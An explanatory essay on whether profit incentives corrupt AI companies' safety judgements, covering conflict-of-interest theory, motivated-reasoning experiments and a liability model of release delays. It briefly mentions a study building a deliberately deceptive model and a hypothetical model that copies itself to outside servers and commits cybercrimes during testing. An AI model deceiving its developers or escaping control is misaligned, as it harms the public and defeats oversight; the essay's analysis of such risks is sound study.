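# Profit incentives and safety judgement at AI companies, and what makes a mission commitment binding

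## What does it mean for profit to corrupt a safety judgement?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to systems that, by their own account, could do grave harm. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks to society. The same companies judge how large those risks are and decide what to do about them. Experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said society relies heavily on executives to judge the dangers of their own products. Those executives, like their staff and investors, usually earn more when a model reaches customers sooner, and critics suspect that profit corrupts their judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this suspicion, and said on the day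 the company's shares began trading that it would take as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "corrupt" covers several different accusations.

A company might finish training a model and run every test it planned, a week before a rival launches a competing product. The safety team asks for another month because some of the results look odd and nobody has explained them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described a similar case to NPR, a fight over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Executives who refuse the month may be acting in good faith. The odd results may be noise, the safety team may be too cautious, and delay keeps a useful product from people who would benefit from it. A refusal alone is therefore not evidence of corruption. Nor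 does granting the month prove that a company puts safety ahead of profit, since it may have had little to lose by waiting.

A safety judgement is a developer's decision about what risk a model poses and how to respond. The most visible is whether to release the model. Before that, the developer has to choose which dangers to test for, how long to test and how to interpret a worrying result. It also has to choose safeguards and decide which customers may use the model, whether to slow or pause training, and what to tell the public. Anthropic made most of these decisions within a few months of 2026. In April it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards against high-risk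 cyber, biological and chemical uses, and it kept the original Mythos for selected partners.

Executives make most of these decisions, under a board that can replace them. Staff who design tests and score borderline results also exercise judgement, before executives see the results. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit must also have a decisive role in safety and security decisions, according to Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026). At Anthropic, a body of trustees can elect or remove most of the board but does not run daily operations, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

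### Four charges in one word

The most serious charge is that executives knowingly trade safety for money. They believe the model needs another month before release and ship it anyway. To prove this, a critic needs minutes, messages or testimony showing that the executives privately put the risk higher than the figure they acted on or published. An accident after release would not prove it, because people who misjudge a risk honestly also cause accidents. Records in which private and public estimates agree would count against the charge, as would delays that cost the company a significant amount of money.

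A financial stake can also distort a sincere judgement. An executive who wants a launch may accept an innocent explanation for odd test results, though she would have asked for more proof of an unwelcome one. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. No memo will show that she thought the launch was unsafe, because she never believed it was. Useful evidence comes from comparing how people with and without a stake in the launch judge the same test results, to see whether those with a stake lean towards release. If errors mostly fall on the profitable side, that suggests bias rather than ordinary fallibility, which would produce errors in both directions. The charge of bias is weaker if outside assessors keep reaching the company's own conclusions, provided that the company did not choose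 assessors who depend on its goodwill.

Hiring and promotion could make a company less cautious even if no individual's judgement changes. Suppose managers reward people who ship on time, and an engineer who twice asked for a delay is passed over for the next senior post. After five years, the people responding to the safety team's concerns would be those who had always sincerely seen less risk. Testing this would require data on promotion and departure rates among staff who argued for caution, compared with those of similar colleagues. A well-publicised resignation is weak evidence because it doesn't show who took the job afterwards. Recruitment may also favour caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that many of Anthropic's staff joined because safety was its guiding principle, though she also expected their new wealth to inflate egos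 and make the stakes feel higher.

The remaining charge is that the institution as a whole may drift from its purpose. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig defines institutional corruption as a systemic and strategic influence that is legal, perhaps even ethical by current standards, and that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. He compares this to a magnet pulling a compass needle away from north. Where the purpose depends on public trust, damage to that trust also counts. Decent people can take part. Every executive might sincerely defend the refused month, and each later refusal might come a little more easily.

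Lessig calls an influence "strategic" when others use it to bring about the deviation. An investor who presses a board to cut testing fits that description, but competitive pressure that nobody directs fits it poorly. Corruption in this sense also exists only relative to a purpose, so profit cannot corrupt a company whose sole purpose is profit, however recklessly the company releases models. Lessig also does not assume that a corrupting influence should be removed, since its benefits may outweigh its harms.

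The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2018) observes in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* that institutional corruption typically benefits the institution while undermining it. His leading case is the Keating Five, US senators who improperly intervened in a regulatory process for a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had contributed to their campaigns. Legislators need campaign money and have a duty to help constituents, and at least some of the five seem to have lacked the motives of an ordinary corrupt politician. AI developers need investors much as legislators need campaign money. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the years ahead, and people who supply billions generally expect a return.

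Theorists disagree about whether such corruption requires someone to be at fault. The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose view Thompson reviews, holds that the people involved must have intended or foreseen the damage, or have been able to avoid contributing to it. Miller calls damage that doesn't meet this condition "corrosion", as when a court system declines unnoticed over decades of thin funding. Thompson objects that this loses the main advantage of the concept of corruption, which is to direct reform at rules and incentives instead of at bad individuals. The dispute may matter less for AI companies than for courts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly called the rivalry between developers a race dynamic and a bad thing. An executive who describes the pressure that clearly can hardly claim not to have foreseen its effects, so Miller's condition could probably be met.

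Drift can be identified by comparing a company's decisions over several years with the purpose it declared at the start. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that market pressure and lax law will gradually destroy a company's social mission. The article's example is Altman's return to OpenAI after the nonprofit board fired him. Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and the company's own staff got him reinstated. This only suggests drift, since the staff may have thought the board was wrong on the merits.

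In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) goes much further and concludes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. "Any" may be too strong. In 2026 Anthropic resisted Pentagon use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government designated the company a supply chain risk, which looks like a tension resolved the other way. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is weaker evidence because, as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told NPR, it came when the company's leaders felt they were ahead of their competitors. The right test, which Kreps proposes in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, is what a company does once the public benefit becomes costly.

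### A conflict of interest without bad faith

Each of the four charges is that something has gone wrong. To say that someone has a conflict of interest is a weaker claim, and much easier to establish. The usual account comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from drug companies. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that, on a reasonable view, create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary one. The patient's welfare is a primary interest. Money is the typical secondary interest, and wanting it is usually fine as long as it does not outweigh the primary interest in the decision.

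On this definition, the conflict lies in the circumstances and exists before anyone makes a decision. The executive in the example has one when the safety team makes its request. She still has it if she grants the month, or if she refuses and the model turns out to be harmless. Lemmens and Singer (1998), in *Bioethics for clinicians*, point out that conflicts of interest exist in every walk of life and that having one is not inherently unethical.

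People with a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them, and invite others to examine their motives. Thompson answers that outsiders can almost never establish motives, that a serious attempt would be intrusive, and that decision-makers are not always aware of their own. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which drew on work Thompson published in 1993, adds that, according to social science research, even small gifts may influence decisions, and the recipient may not be aware of it. People with a conflict may also ask to be judged by results. But most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be unable to until the damage is done. *Principles* also notes that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides. The disputed month is one of these, and an outsider who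 hears the executive's reasons has little to go on except whether she can be trusted.

Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm would be. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger relative to normal income in the profession, when the financial tie is longer and closer, and when the decision-maker has more discretion. The seriousness of the harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether an independent and effective reviewer can check the decision.

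AI developers do badly on nearly every item. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and NPR puts the combined equity of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million for each non-founder if the total includes the founders. The financial tie lasts for years, since non-founder employees could sell only up to a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day. Deciding how many weeks of testing are enough is largely a matter of discretion. Anthropic itself has told investors that the possible harm extends to catastrophe. Outside review is also difficult because, as Gadinis remarks, the companies know their models better than anyone else does.

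This shows a severe conflict, but not how often or how much the conflict changes decisions. Thompson concedes that in medicine there is no systematic evidence linking the amount of money to the risk of bias. He also accepts that some conflicts are worth tolerating. For example, the scientist who discovered a treatment and owns the patent may be the only person able to design a valid trial of it. AI developers can make the same argument about testing their own models. But Thompson would tolerate such conflicts only with sustained, independent oversight, because he thinks that "managing" a conflict without it amounts to permitting it.

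### Compared with what?

Even if someone showed that commercial developers underrate risk, profit might not be the cause. MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, count recognition, promotion and success in competing for research funds among the potent influences on physicians, and all of these are also present in a laboratory with no shareholders. The safety team has secondary interests too, since its standing may grow with the dangers it finds. Rules usually single out money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, and Thompson expressly denies that it is more corrupting.

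Beliefs can bias a judgement just as money can. Lessig gives the example of a judiciary corrupted by ideology without any payment. In AI, the obvious example is the belief that one's own side must develop the technology first. Amodei has written that not building it may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and in the same passage that building it too fast is reckless. He may be right on both counts, but someone who firmly holds the first belief has a reason to resent a month's delay for safety work even if she owns no shares.

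The meaning of a finding therefore depends on the comparison. A nonprofit laboratory has no owners expecting a return, so a difference between its judgements and a company's would suggest the influence of profit, provided that both face the same rivals and need the same expensive computers. A state laboratory has neither investors nor customers, but national rivalry may put its director under as much pressure to launch as a company would face. A company without rivals still has the profit motive but no competing launch to beat, so comparing it with a company that has rivals would show the effects of competition rather than profit.

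The industry's history offers no clean way to isolate the effect of profit on safety judgement. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a nonprofit with a profit-making arm, and then to a public benefit corporation. Over the same years, its models became far more capable, its costs rose enormously and strong competitors appeared. Any of these changes could have affected how cautious it was.

### Whose purpose, and who can enforce it

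Directors of a conventional for-profit corporation run it for the financial benefit of its stockholders. A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not distribute profits to private persons. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

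Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional corporation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and reorganised its business as a PBC in October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors. Anthropic is also a PBC and has been listed on the stock market since November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint four of its seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes. Lévesque notes that all three developers say they work for the benefit of humanity.

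A company's legal form affects what "corruption" can mean. Thompson assumes that one interest properly comes first, as a patient's welfare comes before a doctor's fee. The National Academies committee distinguishes this from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties both have a fair claim to priority. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance profit and public benefit but, as Latsonas explains, does not require them to put either first. A director who refuses the month for the stockholders' sake may then be doing part of her job. Investors' returns are a secondary interest in Thompson's sense only where safety ranks above them. OpenAI's arrangements are meant to give safety that priority in safety and security decisions, and Amodei has publicly promised the same for Anthropic.

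Whether anyone can hold a company to that ranking is a separate question from whether profit distorts its judgement. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) describes the unusual structures of the leading AI laboratories as attempts to protect a social purpose from the pressure to maximise profit. Such a purpose is a binding commitment if an identifiable party can have a court enforce it, and a pledge if it rests on reputation alone. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as Boston 25 News points out.

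*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, which also warns that the company cannot assure investors of achieving that purpose. The columnist treats the warning as a reason for doubt, but any company would decline to guarantee success at something so large. The law determines whether Anthropic's directors owe anyone a duty to pursue the purpose, and who could sue if they gave it up.

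## How can a financial stake bias an honest judgement?

An executive who denies the safety team another month may believe every reason she gives. If money influenced her, it probably did so earlier, when she interpreted odd test results. Psychologists have studied this process for decades, but mostly with students and small sums of money, so applying their findings to an AI company requires some inference.

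### How a wish becomes a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and distinguished the motive to reach an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, from the motive to reach a particular answer. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

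The executive starts with a preferred conclusion, that the model is ready. When she searches her memory for relevant facts, those that support this conclusion come to mind first. She may remember, for example, that the last model also produced odd results because of a bug in the test. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong observed this kind of search in experiments. People who had been led to think that introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, and slower to recall times when they had behaved like extroverts.

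She then holds unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described a serious risk. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to disbelieve a study of caffeine and disease rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, even though they read carefully and could tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

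By the end, the executive is sincerely confident. She remembers weighing the evidence, but doesn't realise that she would have remembered different evidence if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", borrowing the phrase from two other psychologists.

Kunda takes seriously an innocent explanation for many of these experiments, which is that people may doubt a result because of their prior beliefs rather than their interests. Someone with good prior reasons to think a model safe should be suspicious of an alarming result, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that read 40 degrees in a snowstorm. The caffeine experiment is more persuasive than most because the men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women but had nothing to fear from the article.

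### The same file, read from two sides

Assigning stakes at random separates the effect of a stake from that of a prior opinion more cleanly. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 MBA students the same 27 pages about a road accident in which the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Each student played the plaintiff or the defendant and guessed what a judge had awarded on the same material. A close guess earned money or course marks, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The judge had awarded $30,560, and in pairs that received no further help, the plaintiff's guess was still about $21,800 higher than the defendant's on average.

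In an earlier experiment by the same researchers and Colin Camerer, some people learned which side they were on before reading the case materials, and others learned afterwards. Pairs who knew beforehand settled less often, which suggests that the bias arises while people read the materials. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. The evidence for the direction of the bias is stronger than the evidence for its size, and a gap as large as $21,800 may not appear in another setting.

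Unlike a litigant, a company's safety tester is supposed to be impartial, while working for people who want to launch. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) put people in a position closer to this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They divided 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. After advising their buyer or seller, the agents wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that a panel of accounting and finance professors had given the company.

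Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their principal got a better price, and some hoped the principal would reward them with further business. These differences had no detectable effect on the private valuations. In a further experiment every agent received the flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than money did. If so, a salaried tester who owns no shares would also lean towards her employer's view. But the pay experiment spread only 56 agents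 over six conditions and varied their pay by a few dollars, so it is weak evidence about the effect of shares worth millions.

### Would experts with reputations do better?

Students pretending to sell a company have no training in valuation and no career to lose by getting it wrong. A safety researcher is trained to evaluate models and has a career at stake, and her peers may eventually see how the model behaves.

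Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had reason to worry about their reputations, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. They had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the cases were hypothetical, and on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, the two groups differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount.

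Other evidence suggests that expertise offers little protection against this bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Dan Kahan, interviewed for Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, said that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals' judgement, often without their noticing. Experience corrects the bias only if people trace their mistakes to their own judgement, and they may blame something else, as when a lawyer who loses in court blames the judge.

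Concern for their reputation restrains people when others can tell that they were wrong. Clear evidence makes errors easier to see, and it can also persuade people who want it to be false. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people with firm views on capital punishment read a study of whether it deterred crime. Before they saw any criticisms of the study, it swayed all of them, including those who disliked its conclusion. If a model broke out of its test environment in front of the whole team, even an executive set on launching would struggle to explain it away, but she could far more easily dismiss a result that might be noise.

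A financial stake has even more room to bias estimates of rare catastrophes, because experience rarely settles disagreements about them. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 per release, and the executive puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten releases then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that was 99% on the executive's estimate and about 90% on the safety team's, so the record favours the executive's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the safety team's estimate, but it would take about 250 releases without one to favour the executive's by ten to one.

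### Where bias enters a company

Bias can first enter before any test, when somebody decides which results would count as dangerous. A person who wants to launch will find respectable arguments for a lenient threshold, and if she chooses it after seeing the results, she can pick the arguments that fit. Vague wording gives her similar freedom. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people were less inclined to rate themselves above average on an ambiguous trait when they had to use a specific definition of it. A threshold such as "completes ten of these twenty attacks without human help" leaves much less to argue about than "gives meaningful help to an attacker".

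Testers then have to interpret the results. The model may complete nine attacks and fail two others because the test software crashed. A tester whose manager is waiting to launch may rerun the tests with alarming results and accept the reassuring results as they are. Each rerun looks like good practice, but rerunning only the alarming tests distorts the record. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the team repeats the test after every alarm and ignores alarms that don't recur, it will catch the model only 64% of the time, assuming the errors in the two runs are independent.

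Many close calls then depend on who has the burden of proof. Unexplained results lead to a launch if the safety team must show that the model is dangerous, but to a delay if the launch team must show that it is safe. Auditors are usually in the same position as the first safety team, since the client proposes the figures and the auditor decides whether to object. Moore and colleagues suspected that agreeing to someone else's figure leaves more room for bias than working out one's own. They asked half the auditors in their study for their own valuation first, but this made no detectable difference.

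The form of pay may also matter. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and certain rewards affect judgement more than distant, improbable penalties. A bonus for launching by June therefore seems more dangerous than shares that an employee must hold for years, because the shares would lose value if the model caused a scandal. This is a reasonable guess that their experiments did not test.

When employees leave, the people who remain consider different evidence. If an engineer who kept raising odd results leaves, her colleagues have to think of her objections themselves, and people with a financial stake in a launch are bad at this.

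### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. When Babcock and colleagues told litigants about it in earlier research, the litigants expected the other side to be biased but thought themselves immune. Small payments for accuracy did not remove the bias either, among the litigants or the agents.

Making people argue against their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues asked half their pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award. The average gap between plaintiff and defendant fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. But the instructions also included a warning that judges' rulings are often worse than litigants expect, so participants could infer which way to adjust their guesses. An AI company could easily copy the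 exercise by having the launch team write the best case for delay.

In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to some common errors, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. A review board that a company announces after the tests may therefore come too late to reduce such errors. The participants had no preferred conclusion, though, so the experiments do not show that accountability would overcome the influence of a financial stake.

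Disclosure is the most popular remedy, and *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, finds it in virtually every policy on conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that it can backfire. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned more for accurate estimates. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who also earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested $16.48, while those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested $20.16. When the estimators were told of this conflict, the suggestions rose to $24.16. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

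Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel less guilty once the listener has been warned. Disclosure also raised the advised price, from about $236,000 to $255,000, in a second experiment in which 261 people priced houses with the same partners over four rounds.

These experiments are weaker evidence about honest bias than people sometimes assume. In the coin experiment, disclosure raised the advisers' advice by $4 but barely changed their private estimates ($16.95 with disclosure, $16.79 without). Most of the increase was therefore exaggeration that the advisers did not believe.

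Three later sets of experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations, faced sanctions or followed strong professional norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that lying was unrealistically easy to identify in these experiments. Cain is defending his own work, but the objection fits AI safety well, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a lenient reading of an odd result was dishonest, biased or correct. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy, who ran coin-jar experiments with advisers whose reputations were at stake, also warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

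Another remedy is to separate the judge from the payer. The auditor experiment comes closest to testing this, because it changed only the imagined client, and approvals fell by eight percentage points. It can't show which group judged more accurately, because the cases had no clear answers. An evaluator who works for people hoping to find danger might lean too far the other way. Keeping the judge from meeting the client may not be enough either. Agents who never met their principals still leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

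None of these experiments directly tested fixing a threshold in advance. The case for doing so rests on the finding that specific definitions leave less room for flattering interpretations, and on weaker evidence that people read a file more fairly before they know which side they are on. A fixed number would stop the executive from changing the threshold after she sees the results. Someone would still have to choose the number and decide whether the two crashed tests count.

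## When does profit reward safety, and when does it not?

Even if the executive reads the odd test results without bias, she still has to decide whether another month of testing is worth the cost, and the extra month may be the more profitable choice. Morley, Berger and Simmerman report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic's founders believe safety and social benefit go together with profit. The three lawyers helped design the company's governance, so they are relaying a client's view. If that view is right, a profit-seeking company would often choose caution out of self-interest.

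### The commercial case for safety

A bank that lets an AI agent edit its software loses money when the agent ignores instructions or leaks data, so it should pay more for a model that does neither. Amodei made this argument to Fortune in 2025, saying that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Some of these customers have real bargaining power. Two provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

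AI failures hurt the businesses that use AI. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in chatbots and similar applications, found damage to the deploying organisation's reputation in almost 90% of incidents. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the organisation often had to take the system offline. The 90% is probably too high for failures in general, because the review could only include failures that someone noticed. The deploying organisation often did not build the model, but it can change supplier if a failure embarrasses it.

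Problems with a model can also cost its developer money. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's capabilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant cost. OpenAI is being sued by the family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and faces copyright suits that could cost it billions, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Earlier internet companies could usually rely on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, cites Moody's Analytics as saying that the law may protect AI companies less because they help to create the content. Insurers specialising in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even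 hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover against such liabilities, so they have a reason to make them sound large.

Careful employers may also find it easier to keep skilled staff. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that California law voids non-compete clauses, so an engineer who objects to a reckless launch can join a rival. But staff can also threaten to leave for other reasons, as OpenAI's did to demand Altman's return, and those who own shares may well prefer speed to caution.

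Finally, sales pay for safety research that needs advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception. An outside laboratory would probably have had to use a weaker model. Morley and his co-authors argue more generally that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. But this argument can justify almost any launch, because if revenue pays for safety research, a month's delay harms safety as well as profit.

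The evidence that customers reward safety in particular is thin. Amodei has a commercial interest in his account, since he sells the models he praises. Anthropic's rapid growth fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which customers buy whatever works best. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, leans towards the simpler one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and attributes what was a slow quarter for Anthropic to models that were less useful than their rivals. Customers may even want less safety. Kreps told the Associated Press (republished by Boston 25 News) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more cautious about dangerous questions, and wondered whether the companies would loosen those guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that will probably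 answer anything.

### When does a delay pay?

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. A company that cares only about money will delay a release if

s × Δp × H + R ≥ c

Here H is the harm an accident would do to everyone, in dollars, and Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of the accident. The company bears a share s of that harm, through things such as damages, repairs and lost customers. R is the reward for being trusted, such as extra business from customers who prefer a careful supplier, and the company earns it whether or not there would have been an accident. The delay costs the company c, mostly in lost sales.

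Suppose the extra month costs $1 billion, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the month lowers the probability of an accident by two percentage points. These figures are invented, but the cost is not far-fetched, since $1 billion is about 18% of what Anthropic took in during an average month of that third quarter. The delay prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so society should want it even if the company's $1 billion loss is also a loss to society.

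For the company alone, the delay is worth only $0.4 billion if it would pay for 20% of the harm and earns nothing for being trusted. It therefore does better by releasing the model, although society as a whole does worse. A reward for trust of $0.7 billion would raise the value of the delay to $1.1 billion, and the company would then do better by waiting. Without that reward, it would choose to wait only if it had to pay for at least half the harm.

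These results assume that the company estimates the risk correctly. Motivated reasoning, the subject of the experiments with litigants and auditors, can undo an otherwise adequate incentive. A company that would pay for 60% of the harm should delay, because the month's delay is worth $1.2 billion to it. If its executives believe that the delay lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point instead of two, they value it at $0.6 billion and release.

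| Share of harm paid (s) | Fall in probability, as the company sees it (Δp) | Reward for trust (R) | Value of the delay to the company | Choice when c = $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 0 | $0.4bn | Release |
| 20% | 2 points | $0.7bn | $1.1bn | Delay |
| 60% | 2 points | 0 | $1.2bn | Delay |
| 60% | 1 point | 0 | $0.6bn | Release |

With the risk estimate halved, even a company that paid for all the harm would only break even on the delay. Tougher liability therefore cannot fully correct a biased judgement, because executives multiply what the company might owe by their own estimate of the risk. A reward for trust does not depend on that estimate, and in the last row of the table, a reward of $0.4 billion would be enough for the company to break even again.

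The formula also leaves out conscience and law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reminds investors of the company's balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. Directors who take that duty seriously would count harm the company will never pay for.

### Who pays when strangers are hurt?

Legal economists, notably Steven Shavell of Harvard, call a company judgement-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. As in the example, a developer worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can bear at most 20% of it. If the harm were $1 trillion, its share would fall to 2%, and the month's delay would still be worth only $0.4 billion to the developer, because it cannot lose more than its $20 billion.

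The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out an exception to the judgement-proof problem. A company close to insolvency pays for precautions with money that would otherwise go to victims, so precautions cost it little and it can even take too many. Shavell replied that Beard's effect matters less when accidents are unlikely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgement-proof effect.

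The largest AI developers are much richer than the company in the example. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a bill of about $20 billion. He was less sure about smaller developers, including Anthropic, which then had annual revenue of about $2 billion. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, though it had also promised to spend $475 billion on computing over the next decade. It could also sell new shares, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value above $1 trillion. For a company that size, limited assets become a serious problem only when the harm approaches trillions of dollars.

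More often, a rich developer doesn't pay for harm because nobody can make it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital. The patients aren't the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by cancelling a subscription. They may never learn which model he used, and if they do, the developer will argue in court that the criminal caused the harm. Economists call such damage an external harm if the company does not pay for it. Trout thinks courts are also unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that could arise when AI systems from several companies interact, because victims would struggle to show who caused what.

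Trout finds the same divide between customers and strangers in his review of economic theory. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and in some economic models this pressure replaces liability entirely. But it doesn't protect people who never buy the product. Trout gives the example of an AI model that no customer has used yet. During testing, it copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

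Companies' reports to investors suggest that this divide matters in practice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' securities filings, comparing each incident with the filing in force when it began and with the next one. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and the results suggest that companies later disclose omitted risks only where someone can hold them to account. The evidence about money is indirect, because the omitted incidents may have cost the companies nothing or may have created financial risks that they should have disclosed. Linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices would help to settle which, but the study leaves that for later research.

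After the worst catastrophes, there may be no courts and nobody left to bring a claim, in which case the legal part of s is zero. Executives would presumably die with everyone else, which gives them a powerful personal reason to prevent such a catastrophe, but only in proportion to how likely they think it is. An executive who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100 has a tenth of the personal incentive she should have.

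### Can insurers put a price on catastrophe?

Insurance could in principle correct several of these faults. An insurer that expects to pay for an accident charges a risky developer more, and the developer pays the premium now rather than damages years later. The premium also reflects the insurer's estimate of the danger, which matters if the executives' estimate is too low. If a developer bought $20 billion of cover and an accident would exhaust it, cutting the chance of an accident by two percentage points should save about $0.4 billion in premiums.

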